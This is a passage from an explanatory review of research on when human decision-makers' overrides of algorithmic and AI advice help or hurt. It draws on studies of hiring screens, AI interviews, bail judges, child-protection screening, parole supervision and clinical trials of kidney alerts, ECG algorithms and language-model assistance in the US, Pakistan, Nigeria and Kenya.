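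Speed and tenure still leave out a lot, such as accuracy, attendance and courtesy to customers. The testing company also emphasised its test's ability to reduce turnover, so judging overrides by tenure favours the test.

### Would banning exceptions help?

We can't conclude from these results that firms should make managers follow the test. The 25% gain came from a test that managers were free to overrule, so it already includes whatever good or harm their exceptions did. And even if managers who make more exceptions have worse hires, their exceptions may still be better than none.

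For example, two managers each hire ten people from similar pools in which greens stay 100 days on average.

| | Exceptional hires | Their average stay | Average stay of all ten | Average if all ten were green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager A | 1 | 150 days | 105 days | 100 days |
| Manager B | 3 | 110 days | 103 days | 100 days |

Manager B makes more exceptions and has worse results, just as in the study. Yet a ban would make both managers' results worse.

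The passed-over applicants are better evidence on this question because they stand in for the people managers would hire under a ban. Their outcomes suggest a rule against hiring reds while better-rated applicants are available might help. The case for a rule against hiring yellows over greens is much weaker, since the 4% difference is compatible with no benefit. Under either rule, managers could still use what they learned in interviews to choose among the remaining applicants.

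Hoffman and colleagues didn't test a ban on exceptions. They warn that limiting managers' discretion could demoralise them and would hurt the results of those who have valuable private information. They also expect managers' judgment to be more useful in skilled jobs. A firm could test a limit by randomly choosing which managers need approval for exceptions, then comparing tenure, output and unfilled jobs.

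### An experiment that overruled the screeners

*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) came closer to testing a ban, though for a more skilled job. A large company trained an algorithm on past résumés to predict which applicants for software engineering jobs would receive an offer. Over about a year, the algorithm scored some 40,000 new applicants and approved about 800 whose predicted chance was at least 10%. Half of these, chosen at random, automatically got an interview. The company's human screeners decided whether to interview the other half, without knowing how the algorithm had rated them.

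The experiment therefore randomized whether screeners could reject an applicant whom the algorithm had approved. When they could, they interviewed about 50% of approved applicants. Making the interviews automatic raised this by 30 percentage points, to about 80%, and the rest had withdrawn. Dividing the increase in job offers by the increase in interviews, as in the earlier hospital example, shows that 37% of the additional interviews led to an offer, or about 11 more offers per 100 approved applicants.

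The exclusion assumption is plausible here because the interviewers didn't know how anyone had been selected. Monotone response holds by design, since the experiment could add interviews but not remove them.

Applicants whom only the algorithm would have chosen were 14% more likely to pass their interviews than those whom the algorithm and the screeners both chose. They were also 18% more likely to accept an offer. Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, judging by the lines of code they added and deleted, a rough measure of a programmer's work.

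This experiment is stronger evidence against overrides than the job-test study because it randomized which rejections took effect. But it covers only one kind of override, since it didn't make the company reject people whom the screeners liked and the algorithm did not. The company also made an offer to everyone who passed, so the additional hires didn't take anyone else's place. A firm with a fixed number of jobs would need to know whether the additional hires were better than the people they displaced.

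Cowgill also measured how screeners respond to the algorithm's advice. When told that it had approved an applicant, they agreed in 85% of cases, excluding applicants who had withdrawn. Screeners who didn't know its recommendation chose to interview 60% of such applicants, which gives the baseline agreement rate. Under monotone response, the advice therefore accounts for 25 of the 85 percentage points, or about three in ten agreements. But the informed screeners' answers didn't affect who got an interview, and they might have disagreed more often if their answers had counted.

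The screeners then rated each of these applicants from 1 to 5. Their ratings helped predict who would pass, but had no predictive value once Cowgill took the algorithm's score into account. Since the screeners rated only applicants the algorithm had approved, the result doesn't show whether they could have found good people among those it rejected.

### AI interviews

More recent systems interview applicants instead of only scoring what they submit. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned applicants to be interviewed by an AI voice agent or a human recruiter. According to ERE's *AI outperformed human interviewers in a new field study* (2025), the trial covered 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines, and some applicants could choose their interviewer. Human recruiters made every hiring decision.

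Applicants assigned to the AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer. The review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) adds that the number who started work and stayed at least a month rose by 18%. Jabarian and Henkel found no decline in the productivity of the people hired. They suggest that the AI helped because its interviews were more consistent and drew out more relevant information. The trial measures the effect of changing who collects the information. It didn't randomize a recommendation or measure how often recruiters overrode one, so it can't show whether leaving the final decision to recruiters improved hiring.

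In *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) randomized whether recruiters saw an AI's assessment. In their first experiment, 1,108 applicants for junior technical jobs completed an AI interview, which produced a report rating their skills. Recruiters for half of the applicants saw these reports, while recruiters for the other half saw only résumés and an automated résumé score. A hiring manager then interviewed the shortlisted applicants from both groups without knowing which group each came from.

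Of the applicants shortlisted with the report, 46% passed this final interview, compared with 29% of those shortlisted without it. The 95% confidence interval for the 17.5-point difference is wide, from about 1 to 34 points, because only 140 people reached this stage. Different recruiters handled the two groups, so differences in the recruiters' skill could also explain some of the gap. Two of the four researchers are affiliated with micro1, the company that makes the AI interviewer.

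Every applicant had a report, even if no recruiter saw it, which is another case of silent recording. The reports clearly influenced the shortlists. Of the people shortlisted without the reports, the AI had rated 23% as at least mid-level in every skill, compared with about 48% of those shortlisted with them. But the reports gave ratings, not advice on whom to shortlist, so the experiment didn't directly count overrides. Aka and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the value of a report's content from how recruiters responded to it. They also have no data on how well anyone did the job.

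In their second experiment, applicants for one job were randomly assigned to either take an AI interview or skip it. Among shortlisted applicants, those from the AI-interview group passed the final interview at a rate 20 percentage points higher, though with only 70 finalists the 95% confidence interval runs from −3 to 43. Three-quarters of those invited to the AI interview did not complete it. Even people who completed it and failed were more likely than those who dropped out to report a new job five months later (21% versus 16%), which suggests that completing it was partly a sign of motivation.

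The job test that Hoffman and colleagues studied took about as long, so it could also have discouraged less committed applicants. Some of the longer tenure might then have come from a change in who applied, rather than from managers' use of the colours. A long assessment can also drive away good applicants. Aka and colleagues cite Avery, Ip and colleagues' *A Brave New World of Hiring* (2026), which reports an experiment with about 3,000 applicants for American technology jobs. Requiring an AI-assessed interview deterred the most qualified applicants in particular. The AI's assessments also predicted applicants' later employment much better than recruiters' did.

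### Biased advice from language models

Other experiments vary what the AI recommends. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to screen résumés for 16 occupations with advice from simulated AI models, some of which favoured applicants of a particular race. The participants made the final choice. Norton (2026), in a press report on the research titled *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*, writes that they followed biased advice 90% of the time.

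How worrying that is depends on how often people would have chosen the favoured applicants without advice. If they would have done so half the time, the advice changed at least 40% of decisions. If they would have done so 80% of the time, it may have changed only 10%, and much of the bias would be their own.

Showing people an AI's scores can also reduce bias. In field experiments on recruitment for technology jobs, Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024) found that evaluators rated women lower than men, and that the gap closed when they saw the applicants' AI scores.

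## Testing whether overrides help when outcomes are missing

The job-test researchers could check some exceptions because managers later hired a few of the applicants they had passed over. Bail courts rarely have that opportunity. Because of selective labels, they can observe the results of lenient overrides but not of harsh ones, in which a judge detains someone the algorithm would have released.

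Sometimes researchers can observe the missing outcome later. *An algorithmic assessment of parole decisions* tested its algorithm on people who had been denied parole and left prison when their sentences expired. It estimates that the parole board could have more than doubled its release rate without raising the arrest rate. But these people were older by then and had served more time, so they might have behaved differently if the board had released them earlier.

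Angelova and colleagues instead fill in the missing outcomes by comparing bail judges who release different shares of similar defendants. The figures below come from the 2023 version of their paper.

### Filling in the missing outcomes

A judge who releases fewer people will usually see less misconduct, meaning missed court dates or new arrests before the case ends. That may reflect caution rather than skill. The researchers therefore ask how much misconduct would have occurred if the algorithm had released the same number of people as the judge, starting with those who had the lowest scores.

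Holding the release rate fixed also avoids having to decide how bad each type of mistake is. If the judge and the algorithm each release 800 of the same 1,000 people, releasing one more person who commits misconduct (a false negative) means detaining one more person who would not have (a false positive).

Suppose a court assigns cases at random, and every judge gets 800 defendants with low scores and 200 with high scores. The algorithm would release all 800 low scorers and no one else. Judge A releases 80% of her low scorers, and 12% of those released commit misconduct. For Judge B, the figures are 90% and 12.5%. Extending the line through these two points to a release rate of 100% gives an estimated misconduct rate of 13%, or 104 of the 800 low scorers. Judge B also releases 80 high scorers, so she releases 800 defendants in total, as many as the algorithm would.

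| | Low scorers released | Their misconduct | High scorers released | Their misconduct | Overall misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge B | 720 | 90 | 80 | 30 | 120 of 800 (15%) |
| Algorithm | 800 | 104 (estimated) | 0 | 0 | 104 of 800 (13%) |

Judge B's overrides lead to 16 more cases of misconduct, although she has some private information. Of the 80 low scorers she detained, 14 (17.5%) would have committed misconduct, compared with 12.5% of the low scorers she released. But of the 80 high scorers she released in their place, 30 (37.5%) committed misconduct.

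Angelova and colleagues repeat this calculation at a series of score cutoffs to get an algorithmic benchmark at every judge's release rate. They then estimate the share of judges who do worse than the benchmark, after accounting for chance variation in each judge's results.

The method requires the line to reliably predict the missing outcomes. If Judge B were better than Judge A at spotting risky low scorers, the true figure at 100% would be above 13%, and the estimate would make the algorithm look better than it is. The method also assumes that a released defendant would behave the same way whichever judge made the decision. It doesn't require lenient judges to release everyone stricter judges would release.

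Cruder methods are much less informative. If the researchers assumed only that between none and all of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

### What the overrides achieved

The data cover 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. Among defendants arrested at the same time and place, chance largely determined which judge each one got. The judges usually decided before the hearing, using a report that contained the algorithm's scores and recommendation and other details such as the charges. By law, they could consider only the risk of misconduct.

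The algorithm recommended detention in about 16% of cases. Judges overrode 54% of those recommendations and 12% of the recommendations to release, or 18% overall. (These figures count defendants who couldn't pay their bail as detained, so some of the harsh overrides may have been unintentional.)

The judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's would have at the same release rates (95% confidence interval about 1.4 to 3.4). An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the rest did better. The result hardly changed when the researchers weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society. When they extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and put bounds on the rest, at least 87% of judges still did worse.

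The researchers also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than they would have by choosing whom to release at random. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 97%, so this finding is much less certain than the finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm. It depends on an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7% if judges had released everyone, compared with 15.9% among the people they did release. If both figures are right, only about 9% of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct, which would mean that judges were detaining the safer people. But the 14.7% estimate has a standard error of one percentage point, so chance could explain the gap.

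### What the better judges did differently

The estimates for individual judges are too noisy to identify the 10%. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared a broader "high-skill" group, judges with more than a 10% chance of matching or beating the algorithm, with everyone else. The high-skill group averaged 1.5 points less misconduct than the algorithm, and the others averaged 3.5 points more. Sorting judges by their results exaggerates this gap, but luck doesn't fully explain the differences between judges. For each additional point of misconduct, relative to the algorithm, predicted from a judge's first half of cases, the second half had about 0.7 points more.

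The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and used its inputs similarly, so a high override rate is not a sign of poor judgment here, unlike in the hiring study. The groups differed more in how they used private information. The weaker judges were more likely to detain people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct very well. They gave less weight to warnings in the report that did predict it, such as a threat to other people.

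The weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After they heard a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. A chart in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) shows the drop reaching about 12 points at its largest. The better judges' release rates did not clearly change. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but experience, political affiliation and other background characteristics made no clear difference.

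The better judges relied less on money bail and more on conditions such as supervision and drug treatment. If these conditions prevent misconduct, they explain some of the better judges' success, and the method can't separate their effect from the judges' skill at choosing whom to release.

Judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to be more racially fair. The researchers measured fairness by comparing release rates for white and non-white defendants with the same estimated risk. About a third of judges had a smaller gap than the algorithm.

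Angelova and colleagues estimate that automating decisions at the judges' current release rates would prevent about 300 offences a year. But banning overrides would also block the useful ones. A court could restrict overrides only for judges with poor records, but it would need many cases to tell a poor judge from an unlucky one. The researchers also suggest giving judges regular feedback and giving the algorithm the information that the better judges use. They didn't test any of these changes.

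Every judge saw the algorithm's advice, so the study doesn't measure the effect of showing it. Release rates fell by about 14 percentage points where the recommendation switched from release to detention, so judges responded to it. Judges might have done even worse without the advice.

### Why Dane County looks different

In Dane County, the PSA alone did worse than the judge, which seems to contradict these results. But the two studies differ in several ways:

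| | Mid-Atlantic city | Dane County |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 62 | 1 |
| Information beyond the tool | Written report | Officer's sworn account, sometimes the defence |
| Tool | Developed and tested locally | PSA, used in dozens of places |
| Tool recommends the harsher option | 16% (detention) | 36% (cash bail) |
| Judge chooses the harsher option, unaided in Dane County | 17% | 25% |
| Comparison | At the same release rate | At the tool's own cutoff |
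| Missing outcomes | Extrapolated | Bounded |

The tool's cutoff and the way the researchers count errors probably explain much of the contrast. In Ben-Michael and colleagues' data, about 25% of arrestees committed a new crime. Suppose the PSA recommends cash bail for 100 people who each have a 30% risk. If all of them would otherwise get signature bonds, following the recommendation removes 30 false negatives and adds 70 false positives. With both errors weighted equally, the PSA's recommendation scores worse than signature bonds, even if its risk estimate is exactly right. A court that considered a missed crime three times as bad as unnecessary cash bail would prefer the PSA's recommendation, because the 30 false negatives it removes would count as 90, against 70 for the false positives it adds.

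Much of the PSA's poor performance could therefore reflect the county's choice of cutoff rather than how well the score ranks people. In the mid-Atlantic city, the algorithm and the judges were about equally strict, and the researchers adjusted for any remaining difference.

Differences between the courts may also explain the results. The Dane County judge had more information about each case and could be one of the minority who outperform an algorithm, but nobody can tell from a single judge. The studies' different methods for handling missing outcomes are a less likely explanation. Bounds require fewer assumptions than extrapolation, but simple bounds would have been inconclusive in the mid-Atlantic city, rather than favourable to the judges.

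Ben-Michael and colleagues' method could also evaluate a more lenient version of the PSA that recommended cash bail in only 25% of cases. That would be a fairer test of whether the judge or the score ranks risk better.

### Child-protection workers

Selective labels are less of a problem in child protection, because hospitals record injuries whether or not anyone investigates the family. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a trial covering 4,681 children in a Colorado county, where teams of about five social workers decided which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For randomly selected households, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years.

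Showing the score reduced later hospital admissions for injuries by 21%, although this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It also reduced a broader index of harm by 0.05 standard deviations, a result that narrowly met the threshold. Yet the teams did not investigate more children overall, or more of those with high scores, so the tool would seem to have had no influence if judged by adherence.

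To check whether the teams were right not to investigate some high-scoring children, Grimon and Mills compared later harm among uninvestigated children when the score was shown and when it was hidden. Randomization made the two groups of households alike at the start, so a difference in harm among these children suggests that the teams chose differently whom to leave out. Among uninvestigated children with the top score of 20, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when the score was hidden, but only 0.1 above when it was shown. The difference is only suggestive (p = 0.07), but it fits the evidence from Allegheny County that workers can disregard a misleading score.

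The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, so Grimon and Mills simulated investigating the 30% of children with the highest scores. Hospital records could not show how children would have fared under a different decision, so the researchers made assumptions that favoured the algorithm. They assumed that children whom only the workers chose to investigate would have come to no harm without an investigation. For children whom only the algorithm would have investigated, they tried a range of possible benefits. Under the more realistic assumptions, workers with the score did slightly better than the algorithm alone, but chance could explain the difference. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that the score helped workers than that workers with the score outperform the algorithm alone.

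### College advisers and parole officers

The evidence on college advising comes from a randomized trial at Georgia State University that tested a whole programme of alerts and intensive advising but did not randomize the advisers' choices. *Discretion in the Loop* uses records of 5,269 meetings to test whether those choices were related to students' later grades and enrolment, after accounting for the data an algorithm could have used. The researchers found this relationship for five types of help, and they estimate that two in three interventions were plausibly well targeted. The advisers' notes also mention money problems and personal circumstances that were not available to the algorithm.

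This is evidence that advisers used private information, but it doesn't establish that their discretion helped. Advice that improved grades would be correlated with grades even if advisers gave it to students at random. The researchers prove that no one can identify expert targeting from this kind of data without further assumptions. They also had no record of the algorithm's original predictions, so they couldn't count overrides. A college could learn more by randomly assigning students to receive either the help their adviser chose or the help an algorithm chose.

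Parole officers in Georgia can change the level of supervision that a risk score recommends. Assamidanov and Powell (2023), in *Striking a Balance*, studied 8,352 people whose scores were next to a cutoff between levels. People whose officers moved them to stricter supervision were 5 to 8 percentage points less likely to be arrested within three years than people whose officers followed the recommendation. Moving people to lighter supervision made no clear difference to arrests.

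The estimates compare parolees whose officers chose to override with parolees whose officers did not. That choice isn't random, even near a cutoff or if officers were randomly assigned to parolees, as the researchers say they were. The resulting bias could go in either direction. The researchers argue that the true benefit should be even larger because officers pick riskier people for stricter supervision, but those people were also older and had fewer past felony arrests.

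Even a reliable estimate would not show that officers chose the right people. If stricter supervision reduced arrests by 6 points for everyone, officers could do just as well by choosing at random. To show that officers' judgment improves on random choice, researchers would need to find that supervision helps the people officers choose more than it would help others with the same score.

*Risk Assessment Overrides* (Lowenkamp, Cohen and colleagues, 2020) found that federal supervision officers' overrides did not improve predictions of reoffending. That doesn't necessarily contradict the Georgia study, because a successful override can look like a bad prediction. If an officer correctly identifies someone as high-risk and closer supervision then prevents a crime, the records will contain a high-risk person who did not reoffend.

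## Evidence from clinical trials of AI advice

Clinical trials can trace the effects of advice further than most court studies can, because hospitals can usually track a patient's health whatever the doctor decides. Showing advice to clinicians helps patients only if it changes what the clinicians do and that change improves patients' health. Researchers need to measure both clinicians' actions and patients' health, because they can't tell from health alone which step failed, and some changes in clinicians' actions may not help patients.

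### Alerts for kidney injury and weak hearts

Hospitals tested simple computer alerts long before language models. A common one warns doctors that a patient has acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that shows up in blood tests. F. Perry Wilson and colleagues ran the first randomized trial of these alerts, at the University of Pennsylvania. According to the review *For Whom the Bell Tolls*, they assigned 1,201 patients to the alert and 1,192 to usual care. Doctors in the alert group consulted kidney specialists no more often and prescribed just as many drugs that can harm the kidneys. The groups also didn't differ on a combined measure of kidney function, dialysis and death after seven days. Since the alert barely changed care, the trial can't show whether better care would have helped.

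*Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a later Chinese trial, which tested an alert combined with a set of recommended measures on 2,208 adults who developed kidney injury in hospital. The alert did lead doctors to diagnose the condition and intervene more often, but patients' short-term kidney function did not improve. The problem was probably the care that the alert prompted, or the choice of patients who received it.

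Results can also depend on the hospital. In a trial published in 2021, Wilson's group tested an alert in six American hospitals and found no overall improvement in outcomes. *Impact of an Electronic Alert in Combination with a Care Bundle* notes that the results varied substantially between hospitals. When results vary this much, the overall average is a poor guide for any one hospital, although some variation between hospitals is always due to chance.

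*Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies covering a total of 41,837 patients. Alerts were associated with more consultations with kidney specialists and a lower risk of the injury getting worse, but not with fewer deaths.

In the EAGLE trial, Yao and colleagues (2021) tested an algorithm that uses an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to estimate whether the heart is pumping too weakly. As *Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* describes, the algorithm ran on every patient, but only clinicians in randomly chosen care teams saw its results. If a result was positive, they received an email suggesting an ultrasound scan of the heart. They could decline, and some followed the suggestion more often than others.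 *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction* reports that clinicians received further emails if they neither ordered the scan nor gave a reason. The trial therefore measured the combined effect of the advice and these reminders.

Clinicians who saw the results diagnosed more weak hearts within 90 days than those who did not, and *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* reports that the increase came mainly among patients with a positive result. *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* reports that the two groups ordered a similar number of scans overall. The advice mostly changed which patients got a scan, so counting only the total would have missed its influence. More diagnoses are promising because the condition is treatable, but the trial was not designed to show whether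 patients lived longer or stayed out of hospital.

### Language models and written cases

The first trials of language models gave doctors written cases, so they measured the quality of answers but not the effect on patients. Goh, Gallo and colleagues asked 50 American physicians to diagnose up to six difficult cases and randomly gave half of them access to GPT-4 (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). In a second trial, they did the same with 92 physicians and questions about what to do next, such as how to follow up a lump in the lung (*Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 2024). In Pakistan, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi led a trial of physicians who had completed training in using language models (*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*).

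| Trial | Physicians | Score without the model | Score with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, United States | 50 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Treatment and follow-up, United States | 92 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Diagnosis, Pakistan | 58 | 42.6% | 71.4% | 11.5 points above physicians with the model |

(The first row gives medians and the others give averages. The trials used different scoring, so scores are comparable only within a row.)

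In the first trial, the model did much better alone than the physicians who used it. The researchers had transcripts for 22 of the 25 physicians with access, and all 22 had used the model, but this does not show whether they followed its advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, points out that the trial did not measure why the model's advantage disappeared. Physicians may have rejected correct suggestions or never received them. The model scored 92% alone with prompts that the researchers had written and refined, while the physicians wrote their own.

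The estimated benefit of access was 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8, so a useful gain remains possible. The model's own score is also uncertain because it comes from only three attempts at the six cases.

Access to the model helped more in the second American trial, where it raised scores by 6.5 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). Physicians with the model also spent about two minutes longer on each case, so some of the gain may have come from extra thought. The grading may also have contributed, because graders gave credit for good answers but did not penalise bad ones. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that physicians may have scored higher just by writing more, since language models tend to give long answers.

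The gain in Pakistan was far larger, at 27.5 points (22.8 to 32.2), but the physicians' low scores without the model left more room for improvement than in the American trial. The paper concludes that doctors need AI education, but both groups had the training, so the trial shows only that access to the model helped trained physicians. To test whether training makes access more useful, researchers would have to randomize who receives it.

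Another trial in Pakistan varied the advice itself. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that 44 AI-trained physicians could consult ChatGPT-4o's diagnoses for six cases. Half received the original diagnoses, and the others received versions with deliberate errors in three cases. The errors lowered the share of correct first-choice diagnoses by 18.3 percentage points. If they affected only the three altered cases, the drop in those cases was about 37 points. The physicians clearly followed the model, often when it was wrong. The trial had no group without advice, so it can't show whether the flawed advice was worse than no advice.

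### Changed plans in Nigeria

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) had 21 community health workers examine 660 patients at two Nigerian clinics. For each patient, the worker wrote a plan, received feedback from a language model and could then revise the plan. A physician examined the same patient separately and provided the actual treatment. The physician later judged the worker's plans from before and after the feedback without being told which was which.

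The study randomized only the order in which the physician saw the plans, not access to the model. Its baseline is the worker's own first plan, which may differ from what the worker would have decided without access to the model.

In response to the feedback, workers revised their prescriptions for 54% of patients, their diagnoses for 41% and their choice of tests for 33%. They reported that the model helped them provide better care in 95% of cases.

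The physicians found errors in 64% of the original plans, and the share fell by only 0.9 percentage points after the feedback, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The revised plans left out needed medication slightly less often (35.8% of plans, down from 38.3%), but they included more tests that the physicians considered unhelpful (about 10 per 100 patients, up from 8).

One reason is that the advice was mixed. The model suggested an average of 3.8 changes per patient. About 53% would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, while 35% would have moved it further away. The other reason is that the workers were hardly selective. The published figures imply that they followed 37% of the first kind of suggestion and 34% of the second. (The researchers used GPT-5 to sort the suggestions, and the physician's plan was not always the best one.)

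Laboratory tests provide a check that doesn't depend on a physician's opinion. After the feedback, workers added 27 anaemia tests, and one (3.7%) was positive, compared with 11% in the study's own broader testing. With so few tests, chance could explain the gap, but there is no sign that the model helped workers find the right patients to test.

Academic doctors who read only the records also compared the two plans for 59 patients, chosen mainly because the physicians' ratings were poor or had changed a lot. They judged that feedback reduced the share with errors by 15.8 percentage points. The physicians who had met the same patients put the reduction at 3.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Many of the disagreements concerned high blood pressure. The academic doctors had more training and may have understood the long-term risks better, while the physicians may have known what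 would work for the particular patient. The study can't show which group was right, or whether patients would have done better, because nobody received the health workers' plans.

### AI Consult in Kenya

Penda Health, a Kenyan chain of clinics, tested its AI Consult tool in actual patient care. The tool uses GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during the visit. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern and a red alert for a serious one. Clinicians must acknowledge a red alert but don't have to act on it.

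Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied the tool's introduction between January and April 2025. Penda randomly gave the tool to half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The study covers 106 clinicians and nearly 40,000 visits. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and helped analyse the data.

The tool also ran silently for clinicians who could not see it, so the researchers could count how many of their visits would have ended with an unresolved red alert. At first, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended this way, so showing the alerts made little difference. Penda then made the tool faster, coached clinicians and told them how they ranked against their colleagues. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others.

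By then, the tool was preventing about half of the unresolved alerts. Some of this effect came from clinicians learning to avoid problems before an alert appeared. Clinicians could also clear some alerts by adding a missing detail to the notes, without changing the patient's care.

Independent physicians reviewed the notes from 5,666 visits. After the first month, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, or about 6 and 7 fewer per 100 visits. During the first month, when clinicians with the tool left more alerts unresolved, their treatment errors were only 4% lower, a difference that could be due to chance. The underlying model was the same in both periods, so the larger reduction later is some evidence that uptake matters. But Penda had also improved the tool's instructions and speed, and it did not randomize the coaching.

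The reviewers saw only the notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones, so some of the apparent improvement may be better record-keeping. Similarly, in Nigeria, the academic doctors judged the records more favorably than the physicians on site judged the plans.

Patients reported no clear benefit. About a week later, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call. Other signs of patient satisfaction may not reflect good care. Patients who received inappropriate medication were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate medication (12.3%), perhaps because they got the drugs they wanted.

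The randomized trial by Agweyu and colleagues followed almost immediately, and its main analysis included 103 clinicians and 9,347 patients. Treatment failed slightly more often with the tool (2.2% of cases) than without it (2.0%). But after adjustment, the estimated odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher).

The reversal is possible because the groups were spread unevenly across the 16 clinics. The largest clinic had 1,088 patients in the group with the tool and 401 in the comparison group, while another had 90 and 585. If patients at the first clinic were more likely to have a treatment failure for other reasons, the raw figures would make the tool look worse than it was. The adjusted estimate accounts for the clinic, and results were better with the tool in 14 of the 16.

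The adjusted result is about 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to 1 more. The trial had fewer than 4,700 patients in each group, too few to settle whether an effect of that size is real. Reliably detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5% would take about 11,000 patients in each group, and more after accounting for the similarity between patients of the same clinician.

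Some clinicians in the comparison group had also probably learned from AI Consult before the trial, which would make its effect look smaller. Penda had introduced an earlier version of the tool in 2024, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. The trial began four days after the study by Korom and colleagues ended.

Experts considered 92% of the advice in 1,000 red-alert cases safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed it fully in only about a fifth of the cases, and the experts thought the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it were justified in just 28%. These figures cover only clinicians who saw the alerts, so they don't show how many decisions the alerts changed.

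Reviewers again rated the notes more highly when clinicians had the tool, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. More specific measures showed less improvement. Clinicians with the tool were no more likely to use antibiotics correctly in patients with a fever, or to diagnose and treat high blood pressure. They spent about 15 cents less per patient on antibiotics, while running the model cost 4 cents per patient.

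Some benefits may take too long to appear in a 14-day trial. Michigan Public (2026) describes a Nairobi clinician, Njeri, who heard an unusual sound in an infant's heart and credits AI Consult with prompting a referral. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. Njeri believes she would otherwise have sent the child home. If she is right, AI Consult changed her decision and the benefit could be large, but one clinician's account can't show how often this happens.

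### When a strong model produces a null result

Wang and Baiocchi point out that a null result can reflect the way a tool delivers its advice, even if the advice could be useful. An invented example shows two other ways it can happen. Suppose an AI reads the X-rays of 1,000 patients. It is right about 260 patients whom the radiologist alone would get wrong, and wrong about 60 whom the radiologist alone would get right. The AI's accuracy is therefore 20 points higher than the radiologist's. Here are three ways in which giving radiologists access could still help only about 5 patients:

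| How radiologists use the AI | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Net gain in correct readings | Share of net gain that helps a patient | Patients helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They follow it in 5% of these disagreements | 13 | 3 | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| They follow it in 20% of the cases where it is right and 70% where it is wrong | 52 | 42 | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| They follow it in 80% of these disagreements | 208 | 48 | 160 | 3% | 5 |

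In the first row, uptake is weak. In the second, radiologists change many readings but choose badly which ones to change, so access to the AI hardly improves accuracy. In the third, they use the AI well, but a correct reading rarely affects the patient's health, perhaps because no good treatment exists. A trial with a few thousand patients would probably find no significant benefit in any of these three cases.

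Records of what the radiologists decided could tell these situations apart. The AI changes 16 readings in the first row and 94 in the second. A hospital could estimate these numbers by silent recording in a comparison group or by asking radiologists for a first answer, as discussed earlier. Distinguishing the second row from the third takes a reliable check on who was right, such as a biopsy. The real trials had only some of this information:

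| Trial | What the researchers randomized | Baseline for clinicians' actions | Check on their decisions | Patients' outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAGLE | Care teams | Teams that could not see the results | Heart scans | Not designed to show a benefit |
| First American diagnosis trial | Physicians | Physicians without the model | Experts' scores | None |
| Nigerian clinics | Order of the two plans | Worker's first plan | Physicians and laboratory tests | None |
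| AI Consult, first study | Clinicians | Silent alerts | Reviews of notes | Patients' reports |
| AI Consult, later trial | Clinicians | Clinicians without access | Reviews of notes, prescribing records | Treatment failure |

Small additions could have made some of the trials more informative. In the first American trial, a third group of physicians could have received the model's answers to the researchers' own prompts. If this group had done much better than physicians who wrote their own prompts, the problem was probably poor prompting, whereas if it had still scored far below the model, physicians were probably rejecting good advice. Penda could have randomly chosen which clinicians received coaching, to separate the effect of greater uptake from that of improvements to the software.

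Abaluck and colleagues checked whether poor notes caused the mixed advice in Nigeria. They replaced the health worker's description of each patient with the physician's and ran the model again. Its suggestions about laboratory tests moved closer to the physician's choices, but it still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have moved the plan further from the physician's. Incomplete notes therefore seem to explain only part of the problem.

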